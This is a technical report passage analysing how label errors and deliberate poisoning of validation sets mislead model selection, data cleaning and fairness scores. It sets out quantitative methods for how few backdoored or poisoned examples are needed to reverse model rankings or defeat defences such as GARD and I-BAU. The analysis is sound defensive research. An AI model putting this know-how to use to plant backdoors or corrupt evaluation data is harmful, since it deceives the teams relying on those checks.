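Suppose there are two classes, and each validation label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the class, the input or the model's answer. A correct answer then matches the recorded label with probability 1 − η, and a wrong answer matches it with probability η. A model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of

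$$(1-\eta)\,a+\eta\,(1-a)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,a$$

If a fraction η = 0.2 of the validation labels are wrong, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 81% have measured accuracies of 68% and 68.6%. The better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η.

Wrong labels don't change the disagreement rate, because when two models give different answers to a two-class question, exactly one matches the recorded label, whether or not that label is right. The noise in the comparison is therefore almost unchanged while the measured gap is smaller, so the number of examples needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2η)². The table applies this to the earlier example of a true gain of one point, with 4% disagreement and 80% power.

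| Wrong labels | Expected measured gain (points) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3,100 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 4,900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 8,700 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 19,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 78,400 |

At an error rate of 20%, about 2.8 labels are as useful as one perfect label. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent 13 times as long on each label as the crowd workers did. At that ratio, if inputs are free and errors are random, quick labels are more useful per hour of labeling until about 36% of them are wrong.

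The gap shrinks less when there are more classes. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that with *c* classes and a fraction η of labels wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, the gap is multiplied by 1 − *c*η/(*c* − 1). With 20% of labels wrong, it shrinks by 22% for ten classes, compared with 40% for two. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with 36% of the labels wrong, and its noisy and clean accuracies followed the predicted straight line almost exactly.

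In practice, label errors are probably more common on the examples that decide a comparison between models. Guo found that 28% of the ImageNet images misclassified by one standard network had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, the figure was 61%. If 28% of the labels were wrong where two models disagree, a two-class comparison would need about five times as many examples as with clean labels, rather than the 1.7 times implied by the overall rate of 11.1%. Filling a small validation set with hard examples is therefore risky, since many of them may be hard only because their labels are wrong.

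Random errors also weaken any rule with a fixed margin. If a team rejects removals that lower measured accuracy by more than one point, with 20% of the labels wrong it will accept removals that lower true accuracy by up to about 1.7 points.

### Random errors affect log loss and fairness differently

Log loss can rank models in the wrong order even when label errors are random. Suppose one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every example of a two-class problem. Another gives it 0.8 on 95% of examples and 0.2 on the rest, so it is wrong 5% of the time. With clean labels, their log losses are 0.01 and 0.29. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the expected losses are 0.47 and 0.42, so the worse model ranks first. The better model's loss rises more because it gives each wrong label a probability of only 0.01, which log loss penalizes heavily.

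A team that wants a smooth score and doubts its labels could average the probability that the model gives to each recorded label. With two classes, random label errors change this average by the same formula as accuracy, so they shrink the differences between models but preserve their order.

Random errors can also make a fairness gap appear where none exists. In the earlier example, 25% of the smaller group and 37.5% of the larger group were truly positive, and the model found 60% of the positives in each. Suppose it also wrongly labels 10% of the negatives in each group as positive. If 20% of all labels are wrong, only 57% of the recorded positives in the smaller group are real, compared with 71% in the larger group, so the model's measured true positive rate becomes 39% for the smaller group and 45% for the larger.

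The 6.7-point gap exceeds RFC's tolerance of five and lowers the model's score by about five points. More validation data would not remove this penalty, because sampling error does not cause it. The guarantee that random errors preserve the order of models therefore applies to accuracy but not to RFC's full score.

### Errors that depend on the class

Annotators confuse some pairs of classes more than others. As Northcutt and colleagues point out, someone labelling a tiger is more likely to write "cheetah" than "CD player". A common model of this is class-conditional noise, in which an example of true class *i* receives label *j* with a fixed probability $T_{ij}$, whatever the example looks like.

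Chen and colleagues assume that this noise is *diagonally dominant*, meaning that each class receives its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. They prove that if a perfect classifier exists, it has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels. This is because, for an input of class *i*, the answer *j* matches the recorded label with probability $T_{ij}$, which is largest when *j* is the true class.

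They also prove that a model whose noisy accuracy approaches the maximum must approach perfect true accuracy:

$$1-A \le \frac{\tilde A_{\max}-\tilde A}{\min_{i\ne j}\,(T_{ii}-T_{ij})}$$

Here *A* is the model's true accuracy, *Ã* is its expected accuracy on noisy labels, and $\tilde A_{\max}$ is the perfect classifier's expected accuracy on those labels. The measured score is close to *Ã* when there are enough examples, by the sampling-error bound described earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing models.

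That conclusion does not always hold when choosing between two imperfect models. Suppose half of the examples are positive, and annotators mislabel 40% of the positives as negative but make no mistakes on the negatives. The noise is diagonally dominant, and 20% of all labels are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True negative rate | 0.70 | 0.95 |
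| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Score if 20% of all labels are wrong at random | 0.68 | 0.665 |
| Score if 40% of positives are labelled negative | 0.64 | 0.735 |

Model A is truly better, and it would stay ahead if the same number of errors were random. With errors only on positives, model B leads by 9.5 points. For model A, the noisy score is

$$0.5\,(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1)+0.5\times0.7=0.64$$

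The theorem still holds, because a perfect model would score 0.80 and beat both. But the bound guarantees only that model A is wrong at most 80% of the time and model B at most 32.5%, so we cannot tell from it which is better. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the wrong answer look more certain. About 230 to 360 examples, depending on how often the models disagree, would usually be enough to make model B's lead statistically significant.

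The ranking reverses because a mistake on a positive now lowers the expected score only a fifth as much as a mistake on a negative. A removal that corrects three positives for every negative it spoils would improve the model but lower its score, because raising the score would take more than five corrected positives per spoiled negative. With only 10% of positives mislabelled, it would take more than 1.25, so mild errors of this kind reverse only close decisions.

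Toner and Storkey prove more generally that the only label errors that never change which model is chosen as best are random ones, spread evenly over the other classes and rare enough that the correct label remains the most common. With any other kind of error, noisy accuracy picks the wrong model for some data and some set of models.

### Models that reproduce the annotators' mistakes

When the training and validation labels come from the same process, a model can raise its score by learning the annotators' mistakes. The most accurate published model on RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, scores 98.8%. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, that model must reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. Reproducing them is easier because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

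Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures for which crowd workers had agreed on a label different from the original. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, because a prediction that matches the original label is wrong under the corrected one. The choice of pictures may also have favoured some models, since the corrected labels came from the predictions of another network, ResNet-50.

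On the full test set, correcting the labels left the models' ranking largely unchanged. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in true accuracy if the share of these mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to 9%. ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

Even a high error rate may leave a ranking almost intact. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from pictures that an earlier model got wrong, Guo found that 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Rescoring models on corrected labels for these pictures moved each of the top ten by at most two places. By contrast, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tasks in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

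Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, report a clear reversal. They gave 40% of a set of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels, using *instance-dependent noise*, in which the chance of an error depends on the picture itself. They then trained two classifiers on the noisy data:

| | Noisy validation labels | True labels |
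|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pre-training | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

Self-supervised pre-training learns from the pictures before using any labels. Co-teaching trains two networks that choose examples for each other. A team that relied on the noisy labels would have picked the classifier that was 4.1 points less accurate.

If the wrong labels had been random, the expected scores on the noisy labels would have been about 41% and 43%, which would have ranked the classifiers correctly. Both scored higher, and the self-supervised one exceeded its expected score by more. It may have reproduced more of the wrong labels, or made more of its mistakes on mislabelled pictures.

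Data cleaning carries the same danger when the training and validation labels share their errors, as in the Google Play study described earlier.

### Experiments on choosing when to stop training

Most evidence in favour of noisy validation sets comes from *early stopping*. Networks tend to learn correct patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so stopping training early often helps. Toner and Storkey set aside part of the noisy training data for validation and measured accuracy on it after each epoch (one pass through the training set). They stopped after ten epochs without improvement and kept the best version.

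Toner and Storkey compared early stopping on noisy validation labels with early stopping on clean ones in 60 settings, covering ten datasets and six training losses. All the label errors were artificial. Some were random, some depended on the class, and some also varied with the input. Toner and Storkey report that the noisy method matched the clean one in 93% of settings, but they count any overlap in uncertainty ranges as a match. By that rule, an accuracy of 54% matches one of 75% in one setting, because the three noisy runs varied so much. Still, using noisy labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in 49 of the 60 settings.

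The same method can fail with other kinds of model. Toner and Storkey used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree when 42% of the labels had been changed in a way that depended on their class. The chosen tree's accuracy was 18% below the best available. A neural network trained on the same data reached its best noisy and clean accuracies at almost the same time. Their theory does not explain why networks did so much better.

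Chen and colleagues tested natural errors on the clothing pictures labelled from sellers' descriptions. Ordinary training reached 69.1% accuracy when they used 14,000 noisy labels to choose the epoch, and 69.0% when they used 14,000 clean ones. However, the last epoch was only about one point worse, so a poor choice of epoch would have made little difference.

Results on a medical benchmark are less favourable. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training and ten methods designed to handle wrong labels. The table shows test accuracy for ordinary training.

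| Images and label errors | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 50% random noise | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% instance-dependent noise | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Retinal photographs (DRTiD), health workers' errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+), natural errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), errors from automatic labelling | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

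Choosing an epoch with a noisy validation set worked well when the label errors were artificial, even if they affected half of the labels, but less well when they were natural. Averaged over the eleven training methods, the chosen epoch scored 4.5 points below the best one on DRTiD, 1.7 on Kaggle DR+ and 4.3 on the chest X-rays. For four of the methods, stopping at the chosen epoch on the X-rays was worse than training to the end.

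Wrong labels may not explain the whole shortfall. Ma, Hou and colleagues used the test results to identify the best epoch, so that epoch's accuracy includes some selection bias. DRTiD also has only 400 validation images, and without a clean validation set of the same size to compare it with, we cannot separate the effect of the label errors from ordinary sampling error.

Early stopping is also an easier task than judging removals. On the tissue slides with random noise, a good stopping point beat the last epochs by about 40 points, so even a poor validation set could show when to stop, but candidate removals often differ by a point or less. Bernhardt and colleagues' comparison of two finished classifiers is closer to judging removals, but it covers only one pair, reported as an example of what can go wrong. Together, the experiments support using noisy labels to avoid large mistakes, but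 they provide little evidence that such labels can rank similar removals.

### Data values computed on noisy validation sets

Data Shapley and leave-one-out values are both built from differences between validation scores. With two classes, accuracy as the score, and each validation label flipped at random with probability η, the constant η in the expected score cancels, and every value shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η, on average. This preserves the sign of each value and the ranking, but makes the values harder to distinguish from zero. Class-dependent errors can change both the signs and the ranking, because they change how much each kind of mistake counts.

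Noise in the validation inputs shrinks Shapley values towards zero and leaves fewer of them positive. Shen and colleagues found that noise in validation examples near the boundary between classes mainly caused the shrinkage, while noise in examples far from the boundary mainly reduced the number of positive values.

These results cover only classifiers that predict from the labels of the five nearest training examples, tested on one artificial and six real datasets. Values computed with a neural network may respond differently, because it doesn't rely on nearest neighbours.

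### Does reweighting need clean examples?

Meta-Weight-Net uses about 1,000 clean examples to learn how much weight each training example should get. To test whether these examples need to be clean, Ghosh and Lan replaced them with 1,000 examples as noisy as the training data, and changed the loss measured on them to *mean absolute error* (*Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, 2021). For an example with label *y*, this loss is 2(1 − $p_y$), where $p_y$ is the model's probability for *y*.

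If we add up this loss over all *K* possible labels of an example, we always get 2(*K* − 1), whatever the model predicts. Now suppose that, with probability η, an example's label is replaced by one drawn evenly from all the classes. The expected loss from such a label is a constant, so it has no gradient. Only the correct labels affect the direction of learning:

$$E[\nabla\ell_{\text{noisy}}]=(1-\eta)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{clean}}$$

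The noisy examples therefore push the weights in the right direction on average, but more weakly and with more variation. The usual log loss does not have this property. The table shows test accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong.

| Dataset and errors | Ordinary training | 1,000 clean examples | 1,000 noisy, log loss | 1,000 noisy, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 68.1% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
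| CIFAR-100, random | 51.1% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with two others | 70.8% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with two others | 43.0% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

When the label errors were random, noisy validation examples used with absolute error worked as well as clean examples. The proof does not cover errors that favour particular classes, and the results for those were mixed. Another test on CIFAR-10 simulated annotators' confusions by moving 30% of the labels in each class to a single other class. Accuracy was then 88.7% with noisy examples and absolute error, compared with 91.0% with clean examples.

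A model can reach good accuracy even when the weights given to its training examples fail to identify the bad ones. Ghosh and Lan also measured how often a mislabelled training example received a lower weight than a correctly labelled one, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels moved to two other classes, this happened 95% of the time with clean validation examples and 97% with noisy validation examples and absolute error. With noisy validation examples and log loss, it happened only 25% of the time, so the mislabelled examples usually received the higher weights. That model still reached 90.7% accuracy, slightly above the 90.3% reached with clean validation examples. A team that used its weights to choose which examples to remove would tend to delete correctly labelled ones and keep mislabelled ones.

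## What happens when an attacker corrupts the validation set?

If an attacker controls 1% of the validation set, the measured difference in accuracy between two models can be wrong by up to two percentage points, and a fairness penalty can be wrong by far more. When the training and validation sets contain the same poison, the error also favours the attacker, because a model that has learned the poison is scored as correct on the poisoned validation examples.

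### Poison from a shared source

An attacker can corrupt a validation set without access to the team's files. Suppose the team has no trusted photographs, so it sets aside a random 300 of its 50,000 scraped and purchased images for validation. If an attacker planted 500 of the 50,000, the 300 will include three planted images on average, and the chance that they include none is 5%. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) points out that validation data are often as unreliable as training data, since both may come from online polls, crowd workers or web crawls.

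A very small attack will usually miss a small validation set. If an attacker planted five images among the 50,000, a random validation set of 300 would contain none of them 97% of the time.

### How far can a few examples move the accuracy?

In the earlier comparison of models A and B on 1,000 validation examples, only B was right on 25 and only A was right on 15, so B led by ten. If an attacker swaps an example that only B gets right for one that only A gets right, the lead falls by two. Five swaps produce a tie, and a sixth puts A ahead. In general, replacing a share ρ of the validation set can change the measured difference in accuracy by up to 2ρ, so it can reverse the ranking of two models whose true gap is smaller than that.

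An attacker who can't choose which examples to replace will mostly replace ones on which the models agree. Each replacement then reduces B's lead by only one, so overtaking B takes 11 replacements. Either way, the attacker does far more damage than random label errors would. If a random 10% of the labels were wrong, B's expected lead would fall only from ten answers to eight.

A larger validation set doesn't help if the attacker still controls the same fraction ρ of it. With 3,100 examples, a true gain of one percentage point is a lead of 31 correct answers, which an attacker can reverse by swapping 16 examples. When the set is used to choose among several candidate removals, each score can be wrong by up to ρ, so the highest-scoring one may be up to 2ρ less accurate than the best, in addition to any sampling error.

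The attacker could also use this to make RFC delete honest data. RFC always deletes something, so if the attacker lowers the score of the candidate that contains the planted examples, RFC deletes another subgroup instead.

### How far can they move a fairness score?

The earlier validation set of 1,000 people has 50 positives in the smaller group, and the model finds 30 of them. If an attacker replaces five of those 30 with positives that the model misses, the group's true positive rate falls from 60% to 50%. If the fairness gap is already over the tolerance, a score with λ = 3 falls by up to 0.3, or 30 points. The same five records lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

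If positives from the smaller group make up a share *s* of the validation set, the penalty can move by up to λρ/*s*, which here is 3 × 0.005/0.05 = 0.3. Halving the number of these positives doubles how far each altered record can move the penalty.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove a similar limit for an attacker who cannot choose which records to replace. For any fixed model, the group's true positive rate moves by at most

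$$\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,s+\rho}$$

This is 9.1 points in the example, though reaching that maximum would require a model that finds all or none of the group's positives. For a model that finds 60%, this weaker attacker can lower the rate by about 5.5 points, still enough to push a perfectly fair model past RFC's five-point tolerance.

### When both sets contain the same poison

To cause the worst case, the attacker would have to know, before the team trains two models, which examples they will disagree on. An attacker who uses shared poison doesn't need to know this, because the models disagree on the poisoned examples exactly when one has learned the poison and the other has not.

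In the earlier example, 500 of the 50,000 images are backdoored, and deleting them lowers clean accuracy by 0.04 points. If the validation set comes from the same source, 1% of it also carries the trigger and the attacker's wrong label.

| | Delete nothing | Delete the backdoored images |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on clean inputs | 92.00% | 91.96% |
| Matches the attacker's label on triggered images | 95% | about 0% |
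| Expected validation score | 92.03% | 91.04% |

The backdoored model had only a slight advantage on a clean validation set of 10,000 examples, but it would almost always score higher than the cleaned model on a contaminated set of that size. Even if removing data raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points, the backdoored model would still score higher on the contaminated set.

The effect is much smaller for a clean-label backdoor, because the triggered validation images are correctly labeled and a model without the backdoor gets most of them right anyway. If that model is 92% accurate on them and the backdoored model is always right, the backdoored model's advantage is 0.08 points.

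The same reasoning gives a rough test for RFC. In the experiment with 10% poisoning, RFC's model was 3.4 points more accurate on clean data than the undefended one. Suppose the validation set had contained 100 planted examples for every 1,000 clean ones. RFC's model would get 34 more of the clean ones right, so the undefended model would score higher overall if it matched the labels of at least 35 more planted examples than RFC's model did. At 15% poisoning, with 150 planted examples for every 1,000 clean ones, it would need to match at least 115 more. Xu and colleagues do not report how well the undefended model fits the planted examples, so it isn't clear whether it would score higher in either case.

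The fairness penalty would be much easier to corrupt. In one version of F-Attack, the planted examples are labelled as positive cases from the female group, which is the smaller one. If 100 were added to that group's 50 real positives, they would make up two thirds of the examples used to calculate its true positive rate. Suppose a cleaned model finds 60% of the real positives in both groups and none of the planted ones. Its measured rate for the female group would be 20%, and its penalty would be 1.05. A model that found the same real positives and half of the planted ones would have a measured rate of 53% and a penalty of 0.05. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so in practice no gain in accuracy would offset the cleaned model's larger penalty.

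### Five defences with a contaminated base set

Zeng and colleagues tested how well five defences work when some of their supposedly clean examples are bad. Four have already appeared in this report, and the fifth, MNTD, judges whether a finished model contains a backdoor. MNTD's AUC is the probability that it gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

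| Defence and measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector, poison detected | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 in 100 |
| MNTD, AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU, attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 in 1,000 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 in 100 |

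A single poisoned image in the base set made the frequency-based detector much worse than guessing, probably because the detector had learned from it that the trigger was normal.

Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it retrains the model on fewer images with an artificial trigger. A few real poisoned images, which have the opposite effect on the model, can therefore outweigh them.

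The paper summarises these results as a dramatic deterioration in performance with less than 1% of points poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five defences. In the table, only I-BAU had less than 1%. The frequency-based detector and MNTD had exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3% and Meta-Weight-Net had 20%. The table also gives only one contamination level for each defence, so it does not show the level at which damage begins.

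Meta-Weight-Net held up best. With the contaminated base set, it still achieved 56% of the accuracy improvement it achieved with the clean one. However, the bad examples in this test had random wrong labels, and an attacker who chose the labels could probably do more damage with the same number of examples.

More recent evidence suggests a defence can be even more sensitive. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repair backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method alters each clean image to shift the model's internal representation of it as far as possible, then trains the model to undo the shift. It uses 20,000 clean images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. The table shows the effect of adding triggered images with the attacker's label to this set.

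| Poisoned images added | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 60.6% |

For this method, a missing clean example is much safer than a poisoned one. Poisoning two images in 20,000 undid most of the repair, and the damage did not show in clean accuracy. Removing all 20 clean images of the attacker's chosen class did not harm the defence, and the attack then succeeded only 0.03% of the time.

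### Do these results apply to RFC?

These results apply to RFC only in part, because most of these defences learn from their clean examples, whereas RFC uses them only to count correct answers. One poisoned image that GARD trains on repeatedly can teach the model the backdoor again. In a validation set of 100, one poisoned image changes an accuracy score by at most one percentage point. RFC's accuracy term should therefore degrade in proportion to the contamination, rather than collapse suddenly as the frequency-based detector does. The fairness penalty is also calculated from counts, though it magnifies the effect of each bad example.

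Meta-Weight-Net is the closest to RFC, since it adjusts training to lower the loss on its clean examples. But it makes many small adjustments to weights, while RFC makes a few irreversible deletions. A small error in the score that may barely change a weight can change which group RFC deletes.

No one seems to have published a direct test, which would poison the validation set of a defence that retrains and selects, then measure the final model on clean data. Xu and colleagues corrupt only the training data. Zeng and colleagues mention methods that search for the data removal that gives the best accuracy on a clean validation set, but their table includes none of these methods. Shen and colleagues did corrupt the validation set, but with random noise. They warn that validation protocols could be manipulated in data markets, where a seller's payment may depend on the resulting values.

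*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) studies selection by validation score under attack, but assumes that the validation set is trustworthy. The paper shows that a clean validation set can help an attacker who optimises the poison against it. When the model had no regularisation (a penalty that keeps its parameters small), a larger validation set led to higher test error on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With more validation examples, the poison over-fitted them less and did more damage on new data.

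Contamination does not always ruin a defence. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) took defences that normally need clean data and ran them on poisoned data. The defences succeeded in 23 cases with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, in 25 with a poisoned 10% sample, and in 35 with the whole poisoned training set. However, the runs on poisoned data included a step that first picked out the data most likely to be clean, and the whole training set was 20 times the size of the clean set, so the comparison does not show that contamination itself is harmless.

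### Limits on fair learning from corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert ask how well any method can learn a fair and accurate classifier when none of its data is guaranteed to be clean. In their model, an attacker controls each record with probability α. The attacker knows the learning method and the rest of the data, and can replace the records it controls with anything.

Let $P_{10}$ be the share of the population that is positive and belongs to the group with fewer positives. For small α, they prove that there are learning problems on which the attacker can, with probability at least one half, force any method to choose a model with at least

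$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \text{more error and}\quad \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)P_{10}}\ \text{more unfairness}$$

than the best available model. Unfairness here is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates. With $P_{10}$ = 5%, as in the running example, corrupting 0.5% of the data adds half a point of error but five points of unfairness. Corrupting 1% adds ten points of unfairness. At about 9%, the attacker can force the largest possible gap.

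Small groups suffer most because the attacker can corrupt a certain share of the whole dataset and aim all of that corruption at one group. If the attacker corrupts 1% of the records, there is one corrupt record for every 50 of the group's positives when those positives make up 50% of the data, but one for every positive when they make up 1%.

The attacker can also make the chosen model less fair without making it less accurate, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not notice. On some problems, any method has at least a one-half probability of choosing a model that is as accurate as possible but needlessly unfair. If positive members of the smaller group make up 5% of the population and positive members of the larger group make up 30%, corrupting 0.5% of the data adds at least 4.2 points of unfairness in this way.

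The proofs use two populations that the attacker can make look identical. In the simplest proof, which concerns equal positive rates, the populations differ only in two rare types of person. In the first population, people of one type are positives from the smaller group and people of the other are negatives from the larger group. In the second, these groups and labels are swapped. For each type, the attacker adds records with the group and label that type has in the other population, until both versions are equally common. The corrupted data are then the same for both populations, but a different model is best for each, so any method must choose wrongly at least half the time for one of them, however much data is collected from the same source.

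A clean validation set would help, because one trustworthy record of either rare type is enough to identify the population. If α is 0.5%, the rare types together make up about 0.5% of the population. The chance that a clean set contains neither type is then less than 1% with 1,000 records and 22% with 300. But if the team splits its validation set from the corrupted data, the theorem applies to both parts, and no choice of split can recover the missing information.

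These limits are worst cases for particular families of models. If the family includes a model that gives everyone the same answer, for example, a team can always get perfect fairness by giving up accuracy. But the limits cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Konstantinov and Lampert show that, with enough data, minimising the measured error plus λ times the measured unfairness comes within that factor of them. This sum is much like RFC's score.

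Blum and colleagues later found that an attacker can do less damage if the model may answer partly at random. Their classifiers follow an ordinary model most of the time, but with some probability ignore it and flip a weighted coin to choose the answer. The table shows how much accuracy an attacker can then remove, ignoring constant factors.

| Fairness requirement | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal positive rates | α |
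| Equal true positive rates | √α |
| Equal true and false positive rates | a constant, however small α is |

For α = 0.5%, √α is about 7%. This is much larger than α because a true positive rate close to 100% is hard to correct. If a few planted records raise one group's measured rate from 95% to 100%, the learner must find those records to bring the rate back down. The learner may lose less by raising the other group's rate to 100% too, even though this adds false positives.

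These guarantees concern accuracy. The learner still measures fairness on the corrupted data, so a model that meets the fairness requirement on that data may be unfair to real people. Some lenders and courts may also be unwilling to randomize their decisions.

### Stress tests of cleaning tools

Corruption can be systematic even without an attacker. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that searches for realistic patterns of error by running the whole cleaning and training process on many candidates and keeping the most harmful. One pattern might delete a value only for people with certain jobs and a certain label.

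The table shows results on Adult when errors could affect half of the rows. The figures are AUC for telling positives from negatives, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Cleaning tool | Worst of 100 random patterns | Pattern found by SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| DiffPrep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |

All four tools did worse than guessing on the patterns that SAVAGE found. Smaller amounts of corruption also did damage. On a diabetes dataset with 30% of the rows affected, SAVAGE lowered F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.95 to 0.36. An earlier benchmark with hand-designed errors had reported an F1 of 0.87 with the same percentage of rows affected.

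Fairness methods did poorly too. SAVAGE changed up to 10% of the labels in Adult to widen the gap in true positive rates between groups. A model trained on the corrupted data without any fairness method had a gap of 22 points. Reweighing, which weights examples to balance the groups, increased it to 49. Fair Sampler, which is meant to cope with wrong labels, cut it to 6, but its F1 was only 0.20, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training on clean data.

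These experiments corrupted the training data and measured the result on separate test data, which were clean except in the diabetes comparison, where some values were missing at random. They therefore do not isolate the effect of a corrupted validation set. But some tools make their own validation set from the data they receive. AutoSklearn ordinarily holds out part of its training data to compare models, so it was probably choosing between them on corrupted examples. DiffPrep, which adjusts its cleaning steps to suit the model, usually did best when there were few errors, but its results were less stable than those of H2O, which only fills in averages and rescales the data and never did best. These results are consistent with tuning on corrupted data leading the more adaptive tools to worse choices, but other differences between the tools could also explain them.

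### Can a more robust score help?

The simplest protection is to require a larger improvement before accepting a removal. If the team is confident that at most 1% of its validation set is corrupt, it can add two points to the margin a removal must clear. The corrupt examples alone then cannot get a harmful removal accepted, but they can still block a good one unless its true gain is at least four points above the original margin. RFC's total gain of 11.4 points at 15% poisoning could meet this requirement, but most single removals could not. For the fairness score, even 0.5% corruption would require an allowance of at least 30 points, which would make the penalty useless.

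Statisticians often deal with outliers by trimming, or discarding the highest and lowest values before averaging. Trimming helps with log loss but not with a difference in accuracy. Suppose an attacker erases B's lead by replacing ten neutral examples with ones that only A gets right, so that each model is ahead on 25. Discarding the ten highest and ten lowest values leaves each ahead on 15, so they are still tied.

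Taking the median over several random subsets does little better, because the poisoned examples are spread across all of them. If 1% of a 1,000-example set is poisoned to favour A, each of five subsets of 200 has about two poisoned examples. That is enough to cancel B's one-point lead in a typical subset, so the median is about equally likely to favour A or B.

No rule based only on which model is right on each example can solve this. Suppose B is better by one point in one population, and A is better by one point in another. An attacker who swaps 0.5% of the examples can turn either case into an exact tie. The team would see the same results in both cases and could not tell which model was better.

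Scores can be more robust if the validation examples come from independent sources and the team records which source supplied each one. An attacker who controls one source can then poison only that source's examples. Suppose five sources supply 200 examples each, the models disagree on 4% of honest examples, and B is truly better by one point. The table shows roughly how often B would win, ignoring ties.

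| | Average over all 1,000 | Median of the five sources |
|---|---|---|
| All sources honest | 94% | 91% |
| One source malicious | about 0% | 76% |

The median works almost as well as the average when no source is malicious, and it remains mostly effective when one is. The average fails under attack because the malicious source can make all 200 of its examples favour A, and about nine would usually be enough to cancel B's lead.

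With many sources, more refined methods can do better still. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) studies data that arrive in batches of *k* examples, where a share ε of the batches is malicious. It proves that two accuracies can be impossible to tell apart if they differ by

$$2\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

where η is how far an honest source may differ from the population as a whole. With 5% of the sources malicious, 50 examples from each and no differences between honest sources, this is half a point. If the team pooled the examples and forgot their sources, the attacker could hide a difference of about five points. Larger batches help because the results of honest sources then vary less by chance, so a malicious source stands out unless it stays close to them.

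*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm that comes close to this limit whenever fewer than half of the batches are malicious. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to binary classification. A batch can also be one person's data, as in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026), so a team with many annotators could treat each annotator as a source.

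In practice, the term 2η may be the larger problem. Photographs from different cities or cameras differ, and if an honest source can be two points away from the population, the limit rises by four points. The sources must also be independent. If two vendors scrape the same websites, both may deliver the same poison, which would then count twice in the median.

Fairness is harder to protect this way, because splitting the validation set by source makes the smallest groups even smaller. In the example with 50 positives in the smaller group, each of five sources would have about ten. The standard error of the group's true positive rate within one source would be about 15 percentage points, so estimates from honest sources would vary too much for a malicious source to stand out.

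## Can a clean set be built, checked or avoided?

People catch most wrong labels, but they miss most images that an attacker has altered without changing the label. The Meta-Sift algorithm can pick a small clean set out of a poisoned collection, though the examples it picks may be too typical to make a good validation set. Defences that train many models and combine their predictions by vote need no clean set, but they can greatly reduce accuracy.

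### Can people recognise poisoned examples?

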